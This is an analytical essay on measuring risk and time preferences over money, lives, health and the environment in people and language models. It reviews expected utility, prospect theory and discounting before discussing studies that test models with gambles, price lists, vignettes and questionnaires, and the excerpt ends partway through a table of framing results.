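# Risk and time preferences over money, lives, health and the environment in language models

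## How risk and time preferences are measured, and why lives differ from dollars

A risk preference is a chooser's attitude to uncertain outcomes, and a time preference is a chooser's attitude to delayed ones. Economists and psychologists infer both from the choices people make between a sure thing and a gamble, or between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later. More recently, researchers have put the same questions to language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the questions concern money, but they could just as easily concern lives, weeks of health or hectares of forest. A chooser may have good reason to treat risk or delay differently for lives than for dollars.

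The same choice can be posed about money or lives. In the money version, a person can take $200 for certain, or a 1-in-3 chance of $600 and otherwise nothing. In the lives version, a health official can save 200 people for certain, or run a program with a 1-in-3 chance of saving 600 people and a 2-in-3 chance of saving nobody. The two versions differ only in the type of good, meaning what the numbers count.

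The expected value of a gamble is its average outcome: multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Here that gives 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200, in dollars or in lives, so the sure option and the gamble are level on average. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. A risk-averse chooser has a certainty equivalent below the expected value, a risk-neutral chooser has one equal to it, and a risk-seeking chooser has one above it. The risk premium turns the difference into a percentage:

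risk premium = (certainty equivalent − expected value) / expected value

Someone who would swap the $600 gamble for a sure $150 has a risk premium of −25%. (Economics textbooks often flip the sign. This version comes from Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a set of tests for language models from the research organisation Rethink Priorities.)

### Two reasons to take the sure $200

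In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, people rank gambles by average utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root. Then a sure $200 has a utility of about 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of $600 has an average utility of 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2. A sure $66.67 has the same utility as the gamble, so this person values the gamble at about $67. That is 67% below its average payout of $200, a risk premium of −67%. The gamble is worth less to them than $200 because the first $200 adds 14.1 units of utility and the next $400 adds only 10.4, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal utility.

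There is no equally obvious reason for the utility curve to flatten as more lives are saved. If every life counts equally, utility is the number of people saved, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is worth 1/3 × 600 = 200 lives, and the risk premium is zero. A chooser with coherent values can therefore be very risk-averse about dollars and risk-neutral about lives.

But a person can also turn down the gamble for a reason unrelated to how much each extra dollar is worth. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he prefers a guarantee to the risk of getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to assign both of them the same curved utility function, in which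 the second $50 is worth less than the first, and this seems to fit Alice but not Bob.

Buchak's own theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out alongside its rivals, keeps the two motives apart. It adds a risk function r, which fixes how much weight a chooser gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with a low outcome L and a probability p of a high outcome H:

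value = u(L) + r(p) × [u(H) − u(L)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A chooser with r(p) = p² dislikes risk as such. If that chooser's utility is linear in dollars, the $600 gamble is worth (1/3)² × 600 = $66.67, exactly what the square-root chooser would accept. Both choosers value any gamble that pays either a single prize or nothing at p² times the prize, so no number of such questions can distinguish them. A coin flip between $100 and $400 would, since the square-root chooser values it at $225 and the other at $175, but only for a researcher who already knows the shapes of the curves. A researcher using Buchak's theory can recover both functions from a rich enough pattern of preferences, but one choice, or one list of choices around a single gamble, is far too little.

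There is decent evidence that diminishing marginal utility cannot fully explain risk aversion over small sums. The calculation above assumed the person owned nothing else. Someone who already has $50,000, and whose utility is the square root of total wealth, values the gamble at about $199.60, which is almost exactly risk-neutral. The economist Matthew Rabin proved a more general result, which Buchak and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy report. An expected-utility maximizer who would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. Nobody is that timid, yet plenty of people refuse the small bet, so many of those who take the sure $200 are probably more like Bob than Alice.

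### Should an official be risk-neutral about lives?

The case for neutrality begins with the equal worth of people's lives. The six-hundredth person would lose as much by dying as the first, however many others are rescued. An official who makes many separate decisions of this kind will also save the most people over the long run by always choosing the option with the higher expected number of survivors. And if nobody can tell in advance who the 200 survivors would be, each of the 600 people has the same 1-in-3 chance of survival under either program, so none of them has a selfish reason to prefer one.

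The long-run argument is weaker for a one-off decision, such as the response to a new pandemic. Losing every member of a group may also be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise this possibility in *The Paradox of Doom* for human extinction, which would end a shared history and a possible future as well as the lives of everyone alive. The same point applies on a much smaller scale when 600 people make up an entire village. If so, the first survivors have extra value because they keep the community going, and lives have diminishing marginal utility after all. A separate objection, from Buchak's theory, is that an official can count every life equally and still give more weight to the worst case, as Bob does with money.

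Fairness can instead be a reason to be risk-seeking. Suppose the official knows which 200 people the sure program would reach. Choosing it leaves the other 400 with no chance, whereas the gamble gives all 600 the same chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known example of fairness conflicting with expected utility. The beneficiary, the person or system that receives the outcome, also matters. Here the beneficiaries are other people, so perhaps the official should decide according to their attitude to risk instead of the official's own.

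Given these objections, it seems to me too simple to demand neutrality about lives from everyone, though it remains a respectable position. A respondent can give a neutral answer to the official's problem without being callous, or a cautious one without getting the arithmetic wrong.

### Gains, losses and the Asian disease problem

In people, the attitude depends on the wording as well as the outcomes, but all of these arguments assume that only the outcomes matter. The official's choice comes from an experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), run with students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. The students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the 152 students who read about the programs in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200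 people for certain. Another 155 students read about the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a 1-in-3 chance that nobody would die and a 2-in-3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

The framing gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. Here it is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Someone who cared only about who lives and who dies would have a gap of zero, whatever their attitude to risk.

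Prospect theory, which the same two psychologists had proposed in 1979, explains the gap by assuming that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point rather than final outcomes. The value curve, v, flattens in both directions and is steeper for losses than for gains. If we use the square root again as an illustration, the sure option is worth √200 ≈ 14.1 under gain wording and the gamble 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. Under loss wording, the 400 certain deaths are worth −√400 = −20 and the gamble −2/3 × √600 ≈ −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, written π, which are higher than the actual probabilities when these are small and lower when they are moderate or large. A gamble that yields x with probability p and y with probability q has the value π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

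The pattern also appears with money. In the same article, 84% of students chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. These amounts and odds differ from those in the disease problem, so we can't use the percentages to tell whether framing is stronger for lives or for money. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a later review by Tversky and Kahneman, cites studies that support the shape of the value curve for both lives and money.

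Not everyone accepts their reading of the disease problem. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) reviews work by the psychologist David Mandel, who found that the framing effect largely disappears after allowing for how people interpret the numbers. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the sure option better for them. Payne also cites experiments across seven European countries in which people were more risk-averse in a health scenario than in an equivalent one about a bomb. So the setting can matter even when the good at stake and the numbers stay the same, a caution that also applies to studies that have given the Asian disease problem to language models.

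### Discounting: when later counts for less

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value to the chooser as it is delayed. Exponential discounting applies the same rate every year. A benefit of size A that arrives in t years has the present value

V = A / (1 + r)^t

where r is the rate. At 5% a year, 1.05 to the power of 50 is about 11.5, so saving one life now equals saving about 11.5 lives in 50 years. Over a century the figure is about 131.

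Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. Its simplest formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where D is the delay in years and k measures impatience. With k = 0.05, one life now equals only 3.5 lives in 50 years. This kind of discounting also produces changes of mind. A person with k = 0.58 prefers $250 today to $300 in a year, but prefers $300 in eleven years to $250 in ten, although the wait between the two payments is a year in both cases. An exponential discounter never switches like this. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, also describe a quasi-hyperbolic version, V = βA / (1 + r)^t, in which a factor β of at most 1 marks down everything that is not immediate.

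The reasons to discount money are mostly practical. Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, give the example of choosing between $250 today and $300 in ten years. The $250 can earn interest and grow to more than $300, and the institution that promised the later payment may no longer exist. Inflation and economic growth are further reasons, since a later dollar will buy less and go to somebody richer. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, point out that these reasons apply less well to health, because people cannot move health across time as they can money.

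The usual reasons for discounting future money, such as interest and inflation, don't carry over to lives. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to about $11.50 in 50 years, but saving one person today doesn't produce 11.5 saved people later. The remaining reason to discount future lives is pure time preference, the view that a death matters less because it happens later. Some ethicists, including Derek Parfit, reject this view outright, because a person who dies in 50 years loses as complete a life as one who dies today and didn't choose when to be born. They can still consistently discount money at 5%, because money can be invested in the meantime.

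Uncertainty gives some reason to discount future lives, though perhaps not much, because humanity might go extinct before a future rescue could happen. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a population of constant size with no other reason to discount should use a rate equal to the yearly chance of extinction. With an illustrative chance of 0.1% a year, one life now would equal about 1.05 lives in 50 years, far fewer than 11.5.

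A more awkward objection to giving future lives their full value comes from budgets. Resources for the Future's *Discounting Human Lives* described health regulation in which agencies discounted future costs but not the future lives saved. Suppose a fund can save one life per million dollars in any year and earns 5% a year while it waits. If later lives keep their full value, each year of waiting saves 5% more people, so the program never starts. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) cites an argument for discounting lives and costs at the same rate, and this puzzle is the best support for that argument. I read it as an argument about the return on money, so an agency could use one rate for its accounts without holding that later people matter less. *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* (Cropper and Portney, 1990) separates the question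 of how to value a lower risk of death later in one person's life from the question of how to compare people in different generations. The moral objection to discounting lives applies mainly to the second question.

### What people do

The table gives human benchmarks for gains. The figures come from different methods, so comparisons within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows.

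| Source | Who answered | Money | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matousek and colleagues | Meta-analysis of experiments | 33% a year on average | People less patient about health than money |
| Hardisty and Weber | 118 US adults in areas with poor air | 58% over one year | Health 77%, air quality 45% |
| Attema and colleagues | 505 Paris residents aged 30 to 50 | 6.5% a year (median) | Health 2.2% |
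| Cropper and colleagues | US households | 20% a year over five years (median) | Lives 16.8% over five years, under 4% over 100 years |

The 33% is corrected from a raw average of 80%. Matousek and colleagues attribute the high raw average partly to researchers discarding estimates near or below zero while keeping very large ones.

The sources disagree about health, and curved utility may partly explain why. Most studies assume that twice the benefit is twice as good. Hardisty and Weber's participants were on average indifferent between $250 now and $395 in a year, which gives the 58% annual discount rate. If their utility were the square root of the sum, the same answers would imply a rate of only 26%. Attema and colleagues note earlier evidence that the utility of extra years of life flattens faster than that of money, which would inflate measured rates for health. Their own method needs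 no assumption about utility, so their result deserves some extra weight, although it concerns only relief from mild back pain.

There is little evidence on environmental goods. Hardisty and Weber found no significant difference between how people discounted money and air quality, but they asked people about their own enjoyment of a temporary change in local air, which is very different from the survival of a forest. The difference between gains and losses was much larger than any difference between goods. Participants considered losing $250 now as bad as losing $267.50 in a year, and twelve weeks of illness now about as bad as twelve weeks later.

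Cropper and colleagues asked about lives directly. Their median respondent treated 2.3 lives in five years, or 44 lives in a century, as equal to one life today. This fits hyperbolic discounting, in which the yearly discount rate is high at first and lower over longer periods. Individuals varied widely: 47% would save 100 people now over 7,000 people in 100 years, while roughly a tenth preferred the future program even when it saved fewer. Among those in one survey who always chose the present, 31% said that technology would find ways to save people later, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they value future lives.

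### Putting the questions to a language model

The simplest method is a forced choice. The researcher describes two options, tells the model to pick one, and repeats the question many times because a model's answers usually contain some randomness. A price list measures preferences through a series of these choices, changing one option in steps. In one test, Mikaelson and colleagues offer a coin flip between 20 tokens and none (points in a game, with no outside value) against a sure amount that runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. They ask each of the eleven questions 50 times. For dollars, they use gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million and compare each with 41 sure amounts.

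A model should mostly gamble when the sure amount is low and mostly take the sure amount when it is high. The researcher fits a smooth curve to the share of sure choices and estimates the certainty equivalent as the amount where the curve crosses 50%. The steeper the curve, the more sharply the model switches. If the share rises and falls with no clear trend, there is no certainty equivalent to report. The gaps between sure amounts also limit precision. A model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but accepts 10 gets an estimate near 9.5, the closest to risk-neutral that the list can measure.

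Researchers can measure time preferences the same way by changing the question. They ask the model to choose between saving 100 lives now and some number of lives in 25 years, then raise the later number until the model switches. A switch at 200 lives implies a discount rate of about 2.8% a year. Repeating this at several delays shows whether a single exponential rate fits or whether the rate falls as the delay grows, as in hyperbolic discounting. Researchers can also vary who benefits, reverse the order of the options, or set the choice in a vignette (a short realistic story), such as one about a hospital or a pension fund.

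Fifty answers from one model can't be treated as answers from fifty people. The 72% in the disease experiment is a share of students who each answered once, whereas 72% from a model is how often it gives the same answer to the same prompt. A fitted curve also doesn't show why the model switched where it did. Mikaelson and colleagues state that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from the marginal utility of the good, so a cautious result could come from either, as with Alice and Bob.

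Comparing risk preferences across goods is also difficult because equal numbers can represent very different stakes, as with $600 and 600 deaths. A person or model that becomes more cautious as the stakes rise would be more cautious with lives than with dollars, even without any special attitude to lives. To rule out this explanation, a researcher has to vary the size of the dollar gamble as well as the good.

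## The view that models apply one rule to every good

If a model's choices depended only on the numbers, it would choose the same way whether the stakes were 600 lives, $600 or 600 hectares of forest. A researcher could then use its choices over dollars to predict its choices over everything else, and matching stakes across goods would hardly be a problem.

Models could apply one rule to every good in two ways. On the expected-value hypothesis, recent models calculate the average outcome of each option and choose the one with the higher average, which makes them risk-neutral about every good. On the general-caution hypothesis, each model has its own degree of caution, which stays the same in every setting. A model that always refused fair gambles would be evidence against the expected-value hypothesis, but it would fit the general-caution hypothesis if it was equally cautious with dollars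 and lives.

Under the expected-value hypothesis, a model acting as the health official in the disease problem should take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 people if the sure program saves 190, but choose the sure program if it saves 210. At exactly 200, the options have the same expected value, so their wording or order can still decide the answer. This version is the best-known question about lives, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis because a model that calculates perfectly could still show a framing gap.

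### A 20-token gamble over five generations

The clearest sign that models have moved towards calculation comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who gave the price list described earlier to fifteen OpenAI models, covering five generations from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in three sizes each. The list sets a coin flip between 20 tokens and none against sure amounts of 5 to 15 tokens. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, which is a risk premium of about −24%. The certainty equivalent rose to 9.29 tokens for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

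The smaller models changed more erratically. The smallest size was at 8.97 tokens in GPT-4 but 7.06 in GPT-5.4. The middle size rose from 7.23 in GPT-4 to 10.02 in GPT-4.1, which took it from clearly cautious to neutral or slightly risk-seeking. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens. On a list with one-token steps, a risk-neutral model scores 9.49 if it takes the sure amount when the options tie at 10, and 10.5 if it takes the gamble. The steps can also hide mild risk aversion, since a model that valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens would give the same eleven answers as the risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount. A score of 9.49 is therefore compatible with risk neutrality and with a risk premium down to −10%.

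### Why calculation would make answers stable

As the OpenAI models became more neutral, they also became more stable. Mikaelson and colleagues measured stability by changing details that should not affect a genuine preference: the answer format, which option came first, whether the model saw the eleven sure amounts together or separately, and whether it explained its thinking before answering. For four recent models from different companies, they did not vary the last detail, because reasoning cannot be switched off in some of them. They also rewrote the prompt for these four models in 37 ways, including in legal jargon and as the narration of a detective film, and tried about 30 extra sentences, such as a note that it was Tuesday or that a financial adviser would review the answer.

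The table gives results in tokens, rounded to two decimal places. The first row is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. The other rows give the largest difference between versions of the prompt, excluding the most variable fifth of the rewordings and extra sentences.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
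| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Rewording | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

A higher number means a less stable model, so Claude Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four. Mikaelson and colleagues describe it as substantially more stable than the others, which reverses the meaning of their measure. For the other three, almost none of the researchers' changes to the prompt made any difference.

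Their explanation is that these models calculate the expected value. Wording can change a judgment about whether a gamble feels worthwhile, but it doesn't change the fact that half of 20 is 10. If each generation was more inclined to do this calculation and act on it, its certainty equivalent would move towards 10 and stop reacting to the wording, which would account for both trends.

Two of the prompt variations support this. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together, and also when they wrote out their reasoning. Both conditions make the calculation easier. The evidence from written reasoning is more convincing, because a model that sees a whole list running from 5 to 15 can look risk-neutral without any arithmetic by switching halfway down, at 10. Mikaelson and colleagues guard against a similar problem elsewhere by showing each amount separately,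 so that the range can't serve as a reference point.

Stability alone is weak evidence for the expected-value hypothesis, because other rules produce equally stable answers. The same researchers also tried realistic scenarios, and in some of these a low outcome set off a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models departed from expected value in these cases, yet rewording the prompt shifted their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the range between the best and worst outcomes. The shift was 0.15 to 0.24 when the low outcome was just a smaller quantity with no stated consequence. Stable answers in the disaster cases could come from a different rule, such as never risking the bridge. In the token gamble, the evidence for calculation is that answers were stable and models also switched right at the expected value.

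A risk-neutral switch at 10 tokens does not guarantee one elsewhere. Mikaelson and colleagues decline to conclude that these models generally follow expected value, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious as dollar gambles grew.

### Older models could do the sum too

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether older models strayed from expected value because they were bad at arithmetic. They compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5. Each model faced 21 choices. Eight concerned tokens, and the rest were vignettes in which the numbers counted things like tonnes of grain, test scores, computing speed, a biodiversity index or patients' remaining years of life. The researchers also measured how each model handled plain dollar gambles of various sizes, to learn what to expect from the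 numbers alone.

The setting moved the certainty equivalent away from that baseline in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and in 43 of 141 for the newer ones. The change was largest in the Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families, where the setting had moved the older models in between 5 and 13 of the choices but moved their successors in at most one, a decision about a pension fund. This is the best evidence that some current models treat very different goods alike, but it is weaker for health than it looks. In the medical vignette, the risky treatment helps half of the patients and harms the other half, so a policymaker choosing for thousands of people would face little uncertainty about the average result.

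Two judge models from other companies coded the explanations for all 13,538 answers that went against expected value and for a sample of those that followed it, without being told which model had written each one. Most models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

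The older models usually calculated the expected value correctly but then chose against it because of details in the scenario. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 did this in a larger share of their answers than their successors did. Newer models often ignore the scenario. Among GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that did not discuss the scenario rose from 35% in the older generation to 93% in the newer one.

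This changes the expected-value hypothesis a little. The newer models mainly acquired the habit of acting on the result of a calculation, rather than the ability to calculate, and a habit might depend more on the kind of question. The evidence for this relies on taking the written explanations at face value, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such explanations are often a poor guide to what produced an answer.

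### Training in mathematics as a source of the habit

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a likely source of the habit in mathematical training. They compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States, and with an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of gambles:

- 5,000 with probability 0.80, or a sure 3,500
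- 100 with probability 0.33, or 96 with probability 0.34
- 7 with probability 0.10, or 4 with probability 0.20

Each pair also came in a version with losses. The prompts gave either the probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, with the options in both orders. They asked for a choice alone, with one sentence of explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

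The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as the imaginary agent did, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. The order of the options and whether they were worded as gains or losses affected the conversational models' answers but barely changed those of the reasoning models. The correlation for people was only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to their using gambles that bring out people's departures from expected value. Neither group of models chose much like the human participants. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku came closest to them, with a correlation of 0.42.

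If calculation drives these results, they should weaken when the calculation gets harder, and they did. When the leading models had to judge each option from a list of past payoffs, they all moved away from expected value, the conversational models dramatically and the reasoning models much less. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the gain. That seems to count against the idea that written working makes models risk-neutral, but working can only help a model choose if it comes before the choice. The prompt asked for a choice plus an explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not test whether the order matters.

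The evidence about training comes from open models published in several versions. Qwen2.5-7B has a conversational version and a mathematical one, and Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B each have a conversational version and a reasoning one. In every pair, the version trained in mathematical reasoning was much closer to expected value. Checkpoints from the training of the Olmo models suggest that the difference arises early, when a model learns from worked examples, since the later stages had no systematic effect. Olmo's conversational version started from a checkpoint of the reasoning version and ended up further from expected value, so more training can apparently also weaken the tendency to follow expected value. The versions probably also differ in how much they write before answering, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of mathematical training from the effect of having room to do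 the calculation.

Ge and colleagues did not vary the type of good, so their study cannot show whether it matters. Their prompt presented the gambles as numerical "payoffs", without mentioning lives, health or even a currency. A reasoning model that maximises a number without a unit might well be less likely to do so when the number is a count of patients.

Three pairs of gambles are also only a rough test of risk neutrality. A chooser whose utility is the payoff raised to the power 0.8 would agree with the expected-value agent on all three gain questions, yet would value the 20-token coin flip at only 8.4 tokens, a risk premium of −16%. The two groups of models clearly choose differently, but these gambles don't establish that the reasoning models are exactly neutral.

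### When there is no room for working

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by giving a single letter, so the models could not calculate in writing first. In one example, the first investment has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the return is likely to vary) of 10%, and the second has an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The researchers could read open models' internal scores for each letter directly, and they inferred the other models' preferences from repeated choices.

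All twelve models were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between companies. They gave up some expected return for a narrower spread, much as is standard advice in finance textbooks. The expected-value hypothesis can't explain this as a cautious guess by models unable to write out their working, because these questions required no working. Every option came with its expected return, so maximising expected value only meant picking the larger figure.

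The result concerns money alone, and investment may be a special case, as it was for the newer models in the pension fund decision. It still shows that having the expected value available doesn't determine a model's choice, even for money. The models' preferences were also less robust than those in the token gamble. They ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option to another position, or adding a plainly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one to another. Buchanan and Foster then retrained an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, which it matched closely. Developers can evidently alter a model's attitude to financial risk, whatever its skill at arithmetic.

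### One level of caution for each model

A model can treat every good alike without being risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models the same bare gambles in dollars and in tokens, with expected values of 100 and 200. Of the eight models with usable results, six treated the two alike, while Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were more cautious with dollars. One of the six, GLM-5.2, was extremely cautious, valuing a coin flip between $400 and nothing at about $65. That result is consistent with the general-caution hypothesis but not with the expected-value hypothesis. However, tokens with no outside value are very different from lives, so the comparison mostly shows that the word "dollars" makes little difference.

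In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for general caution in more varied settings, including a medical one. They gave three tasks to 100 people and six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max and Grok 4.

- In the drone task, the model steers across a grid in a hidden crosswind. It counts as cautious if it spends its moves correcting for drift, and as bold if it presses on towards the goal.
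- In the clinical triage task, the model follows the vital signs of a simulated emergency patient and assigns one of five levels of urgency. Higher urgency counts as more cautious, and the scoring penalises underestimating the patient's condition more heavily than overestimating it.
- In the investment task, the model divides money among assets with low, medium and high volatility.

The model also rates the danger in each task from 0 to 100. The researchers fit a curve that gives the model's expected decision at each danger rating, on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest), and use the curve's average height as the model's score. They aim to distinguish a model that underestimates danger from one that recognises it and accepts it.

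Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the most cautious model in triage and investment but the boldest in the drone task. The triage and investment rankings of all six models were therefore identical, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. The drone ranking had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the other two, and it would have been 1 without Grok 4.

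Some of that reversal may be noise, because Grok 4 was the least consistent of the six models. At similar danger ratings in triage, only 66% of its decisions fell into its most common category, compared with at least 91% for every other model. Even so, one exception among six models considerably weakens a hypothesis about models in general.

These results don't conflict with the expected-value hypothesis, because none of the three tasks gives the model payoffs and probabilities to multiply. A model might calculate when a question supplies the numbers and rely on a general habit of caution when it doesn't. If so, a test with coin flips would predict little about how the model behaves in an emergency department.

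### What a stable ranking leaves open

The agreement between triage and investment is striking, but it doesn't show that the models treat patients and money alike. Suppose three models have the following risk premiums:

| Model | Dollars | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5% | −35% |
| B | −10% | −40% |
| C | −20% | −50% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet every model is 30 percentage points more cautious about lives than about dollars. A ranking only compares models with one another, so it doesn't show a change that they all share. Sun and colleagues report that the models' absolute decision thresholds varied between tasks while their relative positions remained stable.

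Their scores can't measure the size of such a shift either, because each task has its own scale. For investment, the researchers pooled everyone's portfolios and sorted them into five groups, from most cautious to boldest. If every participant had halved their holdings of the volatile asset, the boundaries between groups would have moved too, and the scores would have stayed much the same. Triage uses the five standard levels of urgency. A score of 3 for a patient and a score of 3 for a portfolio are in different units, so the difference between them has no meaning.

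Sun and colleagues found that the six models fell within a much narrower range than the human participants. The models could easily keep the same order across goods even if their preferences shifted between goods by much more than any two models differ.

The ranking may also have little to do with risk, because the scores depend on the models' own danger ratings and some models may use lower numbers than others. Suppose two models always make the same decisions, but one rates a situation 40 and the other rates it 70. At any given rating, the model with the lower numbers will seem more cautious. If it uses low numbers for drones, patients and markets alike, it will keep its place in the ranking across all three tasks.

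A better test of general caution would give each model the same gambles in dollars and in lives, over a range of sizes, and compare its certainty equivalents. Under the hypothesis, the difference should be close to zero for each model separately. The triage task can't measure this difference because it deals with one patient at a time, and the model never has to choose between saving a certain number of people and taking a chance on saving more.

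## The view that models change their attitude with what is at stake

On the view that content matters, a model's choice depends on the good at stake, the setting and the people affected, even when the payoffs and probabilities stay the same. Its answers about money would then be a poor guide to its answers about lives. This could be true even of a model that ranks as the most cautious of its group with both patients and investments, because it can still be far more careful with one than with the other.

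People respond to risk differently depending on what is at stake. *Pure Risk* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, cites evidence that households are more risk-averse when they choose a deductible for home insurance than for car insurance. In an experiment, participants were considerably more risk-averse about Amazon credit than about goods of the same monetary value. Such differences could come from marginal utility or from an attitude to risk itself. Most experiments on language models have not tried to distinguish the two.

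### Early evidence from questionnaires

*Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, used ratings instead of gambles. It gave twelve models the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), which psychologists had developed for people. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 50 activities, ten from each of five areas of life, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The paper converts the ratings into a percentage of the maximum, so the lowest possible score is 20.

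| Model | Finance | Health and safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46 | 28 | 22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 32 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 78 | 44 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2-3b | 80 | 52 | 26 |
| Average of all twelve | 55 | 33 | 22 |

All twelve models had higher scores for finance than for health. The ethics scores were close to the minimum, so Zeng and colleagues wrote a longer questionnaire, the Ethical Decision-Making Risk Attitude Scale (EDRAS). It has 106 statements about misconduct, from ignoring a "No Turn on Red" sign to falsifying time records for overtime pay, each rated from 1 to 7. The lowest possible score is 14.3%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16.2% and Vicuna-7b, a small open model, scored 43.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer.

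A rating can't measure an attitude to risk in the sense of a certainty equivalent, so the pattern is weaker support than it looks for the view that content matters. The finance questions include putting 10% of one's income into a speculative stock, which might have a positive expected return. The health questions include smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, which is a bad bet for nearly anyone who values their health, even someone risk-neutral. Neither question gives the outcomes or their probabilities, so there is no expected value to compare an answer with. A low rating could mean that the respondent sees little benefit in the activity, thinks harm is likely, or dislikes taking chances. The problem is worse for ethics, since a model may rate itself extremely unlikely to shoplift simply because shoplifting is wrong. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical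 interest.

### The same expected value in a boardroom and a border dispute

Payne used the same outcomes and probabilities in every scenario. The model chose between a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points, so every option had an expected value of 0.5. The points stood for market share, career advancement, a lead in a championship game, or control of territory or trade routes. Each scenario had one version about gains and another about preventing losses. The five models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table gives the share of valid answers that were the sure option, with all five models combined.

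| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Company merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40% | 25% |
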